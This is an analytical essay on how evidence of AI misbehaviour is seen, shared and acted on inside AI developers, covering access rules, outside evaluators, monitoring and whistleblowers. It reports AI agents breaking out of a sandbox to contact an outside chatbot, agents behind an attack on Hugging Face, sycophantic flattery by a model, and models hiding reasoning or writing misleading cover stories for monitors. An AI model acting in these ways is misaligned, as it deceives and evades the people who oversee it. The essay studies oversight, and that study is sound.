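Few engineers read the records behind a decision to release a model, such as a safety team's recommendation and the notes from the meeting about it. The developer then publishes a system card or a similar report describing the tests and their results. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has a section on whether the model cheats or exceeds its instructions.

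These documents let an evaluator compare what she saw with what her employer published. If she knows that a model deceived its testers and the system card describes it as honest, she has reason to ask questions. An omission is weaker evidence. Anthropic limited its 2025 pilot risk report to sabotage by models, so it left out sycophancy on purpose. An employee who had found a sycophantic model would be wrong to treat that omission as concealment. She would need to check the system card, and perhaps ask whoever wrote it whether they had received her results.

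Timing is similarly ambiguous. In 2025, Google published a key safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). A governance expert called the document "meager". A late report may mean that the company released the model before finishing its safety work, or that it finished the work and was only slow to write it up. Outsiders can see the delay, but only someone who knows when the tests ended can tell which happened.

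The best-documented case of a release decision that overrode testers' doubts is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI described it the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the resulting model flattered people excessively. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it scored well on standard evaluations and users in a small trial liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company released the update, began withdrawing it within days and acknowledged that it had made the wrong decision.

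This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The testers had an impression to set against the managers' numbers, and managers who delayed every launch that made somebody uneasy would release very little. But the numbers were favourable partly because of the fault, since people often like flattery. A company can reduce this problem by asking testers what they would measure if they had another week, which turns "it feels off" into a question that someone can answer before the launch.

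Developers can also notice alignment failures in conversations after release. OpenAI uses models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where a user's mood worsens, and then to assess whether ChatGPT caused it. ChatGPT is roughly twice as likely to depart from the company's rules for model behaviour in such conversations. This search could easily miss a model that flatters people, because many of its users would leave in a better mood.

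### Who has evidence of both the failure and the decision

To show that a company mishandled a failure, someone needs evidence that the model misbehaved, that the people in charge knew about it, and that they then did or published something they could not justify given what they knew. Transcripts can establish the misbehaviour, but evidence of what managers knew is more likely to come from a briefing, an incident ticket or someone who attended a meeting where it was discussed.

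The sequence at OpenAI shows how evidence of a failure can become separated from decisions about testing. The team that saw the message board in May had the evidence, and whoever approved the restart on 7 July made what was, in retrospect, the most important decision. If the May team never heard about the restart, it had no chance to object. If the people who approved the restart never heard about the board, they made a mistake but did not knowingly ignore a warning. An employee who knew only that OpenAI had resumed the tests would have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

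The on-call staff are an exception, because on 27 June they knew what the agents were doing and helped decide whether to stop them. Other employees may also have both kinds of evidence, such as a safety adviser who reads test results before a launch meeting or a writer who collects them for the system card. The GPT-4o testers had some of each, since they knew their own doubts and could see that OpenAI had launched the update anyway. They would still have needed someone involved in the decision to tell them how seriously managers had taken those doubts.

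Few employees may both see the evidence of a failure and take part in the decision about it. As a rough calculation, suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 see the evidence and 20 take part in the decision. If the two groups were unrelated, we would expect only one person to be in both (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02). Specialisation could reduce that to none. Including three of the evaluators in the decision would raise the number to at least three, without showing the transcripts to anyone new.

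Those few people may be reluctant to criticise a decision they helped to make, and easy to identify if they do. Two colleagues who each hold half of the evidence could avoid the problem of reluctance by comparing what they know, but they have to realise that the other half exists, and the company's access rules have to let them discuss it.

The published incidents support the claim that evidence gets divided, but they don't reliably show how often managers deliberately ignore it. Most of these accounts come from the developers themselves, who chose what to disclose, and a company that had knowingly suppressed a warning would be unlikely to publish the details. The accounts also describe what models did in much more detail than what managers did. In October, for example, Anthropic described several kinds of unintended action and said that it had briefed the White House and notified every government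 agency involved. An engineer who found a transcript of one of these actions could see what Claude had done, but she would have had to ask the people who handled the notification whether Anthropic had told the agency promptly.

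## Who has access to the evidence inside AI developers

Companies with valuable secrets usually let each employee open only the records her job requires, which is called role-based access. At an AI developer, the engineer in charge of a training run might have access to every transcript from that run but no security tickets, while a lawyer checking the system card might see the test scores but not the transcripts behind them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that employees with limited visibility, as well as customers and governments, may be unable to tell whether a company is following its own safety framework.

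### From the research team to the rest of the company

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model in research works in sandboxes cut off from the internet. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model for real work. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems.

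OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. It probably also lets more people see the model misbehave, because anyone who gives it a task sees part of what it does. The reviewers have to decide before those people start using it. They have tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, and replays of past jobs from Codex, the company's coding assistant, but they don't yet have complaints from hundreds of colleagues.

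Some models never reach the public, so only employees and invited outsiders can find the faults in them. Most of the activity in the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

A company can also keep a project secret from most of its own staff. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was limiting knowledge of sensitive algorithms and new products to selected staff, a practice called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to the project. OpenAI had begun tightening its security in 2024 and sped this up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model.

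AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of press stories that relied on unnamed insiders, includes a December 2025 report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. A company may still share internally what it withholds from the public, so the account of tenting is better evidence of what employees can see. That account is more than a year old, however, and the rules may have changed since.

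### What restricted access protects and what it costs

A developer's most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. People with legitimate access sometimes misuse it. *Third-party compliance reviews* describes an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a configuration error during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. It also cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

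Some research findings are also dangerous. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

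The case for secrecy here is strong, because someone who learned the method might be able to attack systems that have not yet moved to newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. But the statement also says that the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government "promptly", and nobody can check that without the dates they are withholding. The government knows when it received the reports, but not necessarily how long the companies had known. If the companies had delayed, the employees able to reveal it would mostly be the few with access to the findings, and they would be easy to identify.

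An employee who sends a document to a regulator is easier to identify when fewer people can open it. Suppose a memo records that a model deceived its testers and that managers decided to release the model anyway. One reader sends the memo to a regulator, and the company finds two independent clues to the sender's identity, each of which would fit one in five of the other readers by chance. If 600 people can open the memo, about 24 other readers match both clues, so the sender is one of roughly 25 suspects. If six people can open it, there is an 82% chance that only the sender matches.

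Someone is also more likely to object when more people read the memo. If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of recognising the problem and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95% with 600 readers and 3% with six. The six probably include the people best able to understand the memo, but even if each of them had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one report would be only 47%.

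The risk of theft grows in the same way. If each reader has a one in 10,000 chance of selling what she reads to a foreign government, going from six readers to 600 raises the overall risk from 0.06% to almost 6%. That could be disastrous for model weights or a method of breaking encryption, but a stolen memo would mostly be embarrassing. A company can often let 600 people read that a model escaped its sandbox while letting only six read how it escaped. *Third-party compliance reviews* suggests that employees could read a lightly redacted version of an outside review of their company's safety practices under a non-disclosure agreement.

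### How large the safety teams are

No leading developer appears to publish how many of its employees can read raw transcripts, how many evaluate models before release, or how many know about its most capable unreleased model. The few available figures cover whole teams and come from insiders and the press.

- Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work.
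- OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which the company created in September 2024 and had disbanded by February 2026, had seven members, according to AIWI.
- Safety staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, numbered two or three for most of 2025, according to former employees whose accounts AIWI summarises.

None of these figures is a count of evaluators. The Mission Alignment team existed to promote the company's mission, so its members may have read few transcripts. The xAI figure comes from a story about sexual images rather than deception or reward hacking. A few dozen safety specialists at a large developer is a reasonable guess, but developers have grown quickly since 2024, and an unknown number of training and security engineers see the same evidence.

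Under the first section's invented figures, each evaluator has a 10.8% chance of producing an effective report. If people act independently, the chance of at least one such report is 20% for a team of two, 29% for a team of three, 84% for a team of 16 and 97% for a team of 30. People who resign over safety are probably more willing to speak than those who stay, so resignations that cut a team from 30 to 16 would probably lower its chance below 84%. If the remaining 16 were half as willing as the original group, their chance would be 59%.

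### What data workers and contract testers see

These counts leave out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, SF Public Press reports. California's SB 53 does not protect contractors, as a later section explains. Many are data workers, who write, label or grade the text and images that developers use in training. They can see raw evidence of safety problems every day. More than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI told Business Insider in 2025 that they had seen users ask Grok, the company's chatbot, for sexual images of children. Some said that Grok had produced such images.

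A worker who reads conversations like these can describe what a user asked and what the model did, but would not normally see whether the company had told the authorities. According to AIWI, xAI made no reports in 2024 to the US centre that collects them, but that information does not appear in any conversation with Grok.

Contract red-teamers see more of an unfinished model, but only for a limited time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. According to AIWI's summary of the story, testers said they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing that had once lasted six months, so someone with a few days might have found nothing. The testers also said they had tested earlier versions of models, not the ones OpenAI released, so a worrying result would not have proved that the released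 model had the same fault.

The confidentiality terms for red-teamers and data workers are mostly private. Outside evaluators' terms are much better documented, because several evaluation organisations insist on publishing them.

### Outside evaluators

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. By spring 2026, however, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

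In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, testing and deployment, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. OpenAI announced four such arrangements in November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's work at Anthropic from August to October. Its information on METR's staffing at Anthropic comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and its information on Apollo's staffing comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

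| Evaluator | Time and staff | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time people | Data on model performance, computing power and staffing, employee surveys, about 15 interviews | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models; Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Selected public and unreleased models, unfinished versions, training data, monitoring systems | Free discussion only with pre-approved employees; OpenAI may request redactions |
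| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts | No publication of results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |

OpenAI's rules on conversations most affect what an employee could tell these visitors. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak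 to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised in September. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion.

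The terms give the evaluators some independence. Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI took payment, although the developers covered computing costs. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A finding about a model used only inside OpenAI could therefore reach people who oversee the company, even though the public would never see it.

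METR's work at Anthropic shows how much can depend on unpublished records. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

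The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so this is weak evidence of concealment. But an employee with access only to the public version could not tell how close the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

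Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its broader conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and describe many of them. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it.

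### When AI systems write the code and read the logs

AI systems can produce far more work than anyone has time to check. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has strict controls on research partly because models in training take huge numbers of actions without a person looking at each one. OpenAI also uses larger teams of agents in research than it offers to customers, including 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One person spending 30 seconds on each of those agents would need about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

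The amount of work that needs checking is probably growing quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If new versions arrive twice as fast and the number of evaluators doesn't double, each evaluator has less time for each version.

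Engineers may also stop knowing how their own systems work. The misapplied penalty in Google's training run, for example, would have been hard to notice for anyone who didn't know how the grader worked. If one model writes a grader and another reviews it, perhaps nobody will know how it works.

Software can read every log, which people never could. OpenAI now monitors all use of its frontier models in research and by staff. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after another two and a half hours. Earlier that year, OpenAI took 55 days after the first sighting of the agents' message board to connect its models with the Hugging Face attack.

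That is a large improvement, but it is one case that OpenAI chose to publish, and software can recognise a forbidden connection more easily than a subtle lie. METR found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In its February and March assessment of the four developers, METR had also concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing.

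Monitoring can reveal more serious cases to fewer people. Suppose a company's models produce 10 million transcripts a week, ten of which show a serious failure. If 1,000 employees each read 50 random transcripts a week, together they will see one of these failures about every 20 weeks. A monitor that catches eight of the ten each week finds 160 times as many, but if it sends them only to a five-person security team, no one else sees them. If the monitor misses a new kind of failure, the team won't see it, and neither will the other employees if they have stopped reading transcripts. Sending everyone a few random transcripts each week would preserve some chance of finding it.

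OpenAI expects employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, a feature that checks for risky actions and refers them back to the person who gave the model the task. That person can usually judge the actions better than a security officer can.

AI can also make a single employee a much better investigator. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR used them mostly to analyse data, which helped its very small team work through a large amount of material. Similarly, an engineer with permission to read old training transcripts could have a model search thousands of them in an afternoon for signs of the behaviour that worries her. The company's logs would record her search.

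## Who has spoken up from AI developers so far

The table lists 17 people who have publicly raised concerns about an AI developer they worked for. The list is incomplete, and some of these people only loosely fit the definition of whistleblowing because they warned about AI in general.

| Person, employer and year | Job and rank | What they had seen directly | First channel | Later channel | Still employed there | Outcome |
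|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Co-leader, Ethical AI team | Google's objections to her paper on language models | Managers | Public | No (she says fired, Google says resigned) | Scrutiny, changes to internal policy |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | Software engineering manager | Violent images from Microsoft's image generator | Internal report | Regulator, public | Yes | Microsoft changed the product |
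| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Researcher, Superalignment team | Security he thought too weak | Memo, including to board members | Podcast interview | No, fired | Reason still disputed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Governance researcher | The exit agreement he refused to sign | Online posts on leaving | Press, open letter | No, resigned | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Co-leader, Superalignment team | His team's shortage of resources | Company leaders | Posts on X | No, resigned | OpenAI defended its safety work |
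| Six other named "Right to Warn" signatories, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024 | Mostly safety researchers | Safety work and company culture | Open letter | Senate testimony (one person) | One of six | Influenced whistleblower bills |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | Senior policy adviser | Limits on what he could publish | Draft essay shown to Altman and others | Published essay | No, left | Planned to continue at a non-profit |
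| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Pre-training researcher | Development practices, colleagues' fears | Post on X on leaving | City council hearing | No, resigned | Calls for action in Congress |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Led launch safety reports | How OpenAI prepared its launches | Essay in *The Atlantic* | None known | No, resigned | OpenAI said it was improving its safeguards |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Two researchers and a programme manager | The Hugging Face investigation, models becoming harder to monitor | Their ordinary work | Letter to three oversight bodies | No, fired | Questions from members of Congress |

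Ten of the 17 spoke publicly only when they left or afterwards. Five lost their jobs in a dispute, if Gebru's account is right. The two who stayed are Jones, who reported internally before going to a regulator and the public, and Neel Nanda, who runs a research team at Google DeepMind and signed the June 2024 "Right to Warn" open letter.

Six of the seven people who signed that letter by name had already left their companies. Four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). In September of that year, William Saunders, one of the former employees, told the Senate that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe.

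The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covers the dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent some time on safety, is not in the table because he is not known to have raised a concern. The details of Aschenbrenner's case come from Aschenbrenner himself, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI #8*. He said the alleged leak was a planning document that he had stripped of sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for giving board members a memo about its weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. A similar dispute arose two years later, when OpenAI fired three more safety staff.

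### A resignation that reached Congress

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, gave up his equity and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade. He had worked on pre-training research for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also criticised unsafe development practices and said people were underestimating what AI could do. The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

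Coxon worked on pre-training, the stage with the least behaviour to observe, so his job gave him no special view of alignment failures. It did let him hear his colleagues' views, and two of them confirmed those views while still employed at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Samuel Marks wrote that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years.

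Dozens of members of Congress then called for action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). The News International reports that three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate backed the same legislation. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign of urgency. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

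David Robinson probably knew more about how a developer handles its test results. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and said he had led the writing of the safety reports for major launches. Someone in that position may learn both what the testers found and what the company decided to publish, but the published extracts of his essay are mostly about OpenAI's general approach. He argued that releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) found no reported connection between his departure and the dismissals at OpenAI that same week.

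### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. All three worked closely with people outside the company or worked on questions that outsiders cared about.

Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor models by reading their written reasoning. He had been trying to find out why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models, and was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment and also worked on that investigation. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

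OpenAI has given only general reasons for the firings. On 9 October, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

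OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had supplied one of the investigators for METR's inquiry. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking its model designs. The company had some reason to be on guard, since the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

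The researchers responded on 8 October with a public letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They addressed it to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Each researcher gave a separate account in the letter and in posts on X.

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Communicating with METR was his job, and the three say that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while it was under way.
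- Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni said he had kept his managers informed, discussed his work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

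They also denied being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique that could make Astra harder to monitor. They argued that the article had damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

Nobody disputes that the three had authorised contact with outsiders, at least for some of their work. The dispute is over what they shared, whether it was confidential, what the rules were at the time and why OpenAI chose dismissal. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a rule about private messaging without revealing any secrets, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people whose work it finds inconvenient. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages.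 The messages may no longer exist, in which case neither side can use them to prove whether there was a leak.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three fired employees had shared and with whom, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". But the three said they had disclosed nothing confidential and had only done their jobs, which is closer to duty speech (what employees say as part of their work) than to whistleblowing.

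Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with outside evaluators. Instead, OpenAI announced four new arrangements in November. But as the previous section described, Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Those employees now have clearer permission than Korbak says he had. For everyone else, a private conversation with an evaluator looks riskier than it did in September, whichever account of the dismissals is true.

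### What unnamed insiders have disclosed

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has compiled the largest collection of whistleblowing cases from AI companies. It found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and has published 22 that it considered relevant to AI safety or to the leading developers. Of these, six involve named whistleblowers and 16 rely on anonymous insiders who spoke between March 2025 and February 2026.

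AIWI compiled the cases from public information and asked the whistleblowers to review them, though not all replied. It did not ask any of the companies to corroborate the accounts, so mistakes are more likely to favour the whistleblowers. The named group is also broader than the table above, and includes Jack Poulson, who objected to a surveillance project at Google, Frances Haugen, who disclosed harms from Facebook's algorithms, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported problems with Tesla's driver-assistance system. AIWI counts Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter as one case.

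Four of the six named cases began with an internal report, which fits the evidence from other workplaces. AIWI also finds that all six affected the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and any case well known enough to be included would have attracted some. Only two significantly influenced new laws.

Most of the anonymous cases reached the public through journalists. AIWI's summary attributes six to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list has seven for OpenAI, six for xAI, two for Meta and one for Anthropic. The most serious include the xAI workers' reports about sexual images of children, described earlier, and a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Several are less closely related to safety, such as one about the slow progress of a data-centre project. In at least three, the main sources worked for the government or non-profits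 rather than the developer.

One case shows that future sources risk being identified. In February 2026, an anonymous insider revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, email and documents. The team gave it news articles and used it to identify which employees could have seen the information in them.

AIWI's collection ended before two of the most relevant disclosures. In September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Business Standard published a shortened version of the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so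 the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The *Times* saw the messages, which makes this account stronger than one based on memory. Casar and the other lawmakers noted that OpenAI had left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August.

Mills's November article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning completely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Multiple employees felt executives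 had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate exists, but not what share of the staff agrees with them. Some of the sources worked outside both companies, and people who want training to stop have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

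### Hidden facts and general warnings

Revealing a fact that an employer has hidden is different from warning that AI is dangerous. Four of the table's ten rows involve a specific fact about the company: Gebru's paper, the images Jones found, the security gaps Aschenbrenner described and Kokotajlo's exit agreement. Five are general warnings or criticisms. The October dismissals belong in neither group, because the researchers deny having disclosed anything. Leike, who complained that his team had too few resources, and Brundage, who complained of limits on publishing, are borderline. If both count as specific, the totals are six specific and three general.

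The anonymous cases are much more specific. Fifteen of AIWI's 16 cases contain at least one concrete claim about a company or a government customer. The exception is a general account of disorder at xAI as half of its founders left. The later *New York Times* story is also specific, while the Axios story is mostly general apart from its claims about hidden reasoning.

Confidentiality agreements probably explain much of this contrast. An employee who signs her name can warn about AI without breaching a contract, but if she reveals a test result, her employer can identify and sue her. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the "Right to Warn" signatories for offering few details, but their letter was partly about the agreements that prevented them from giving any. Kokotajlo gave up a lot to avoid signing the exit agreement, but he was still bound by the confidentiality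 terms he had accepted when he joined. According to Fortune (2024), he also thought OpenAI discouraged staff from publishing research on the risks of highly capable AI, and Brundage said the limits on his published research had become increasingly restrictive.

Specific disclosures gave companies a definite problem to fix. OpenAI dropped its exit terms soon after the press described them, and Meta revised its chatbot policy after the leak. General warnings have had a slower and wider effect. The "Right to Warn" letter influenced California's SB 53, which became law 15 months later. Coxon's post got far more attention than the two emails about monitoring, but it gave Congress no particular failure to investigate.

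None of the ten rows or AIWI's 16 anonymous cases reveals that a model deceived its developer or gamed its training. The public learned about such failures mainly from the developers, from AISI and, in July 2026, from a victim of an attack. The exceptions are Axios' report and The Information's article about Astra, which both relied on people whose names and jobs remain secret.

### Why so few engineers speak publicly

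Thirteen of the 17 people named in the table worked on safety, alignment, ethics or policy. Two others, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler, did related research at OpenAI, which leaves only Jones and Coxon. If safety and policy staff made up 5% of the workforce, each would have been about 60 times as likely as any other employee to appear in the table. That exaggerates the real difference, because lists of people with AI safety concerns naturally include many safety researchers.

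No one in the table worked in infrastructure or security. Ziegler and Carroll Wainwright, another signatory, helped develop the use of human feedback in training, so there is some reinforcement learning expertise. But nobody is known to have come from the teams that now run large-scale reinforcement learning. The anonymous sources are more varied and include engineers at Meta, data workers at xAI and at least one person who tested OpenAI's o3 model. Some of the engineers missing from the table may therefore be talking to journalists anonymously.

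Finance staff may have revealed so many corporate frauds because they had access to the false accounts, but access explains less well who has spoken up at AI developers. Reinforcement learning engineers can see a model cheating during training, and OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack. These employees see at least as much of some failures as a governance researcher does. They may see less of the decisions that follow and of the evidence that separates a serious failure from a software fault. That could explain why a security engineer doesn't accuse managers of ignoring a risk, but not why no one from these teams has described a model's behaviour.

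Another possibility is that engineers report problems internally and somebody fixes them, so nobody needs to become a whistleblower. This must happen often, because developers' incident reports describe many faults that unnamed staff found. Anthropic's delay to pre-training suggests that security concerns can sometimes affect even a major schedule. But internal reporting doesn't always work. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives were overruled, and safety staff at X and xAI repeatedly warned managers about sexual images without success.

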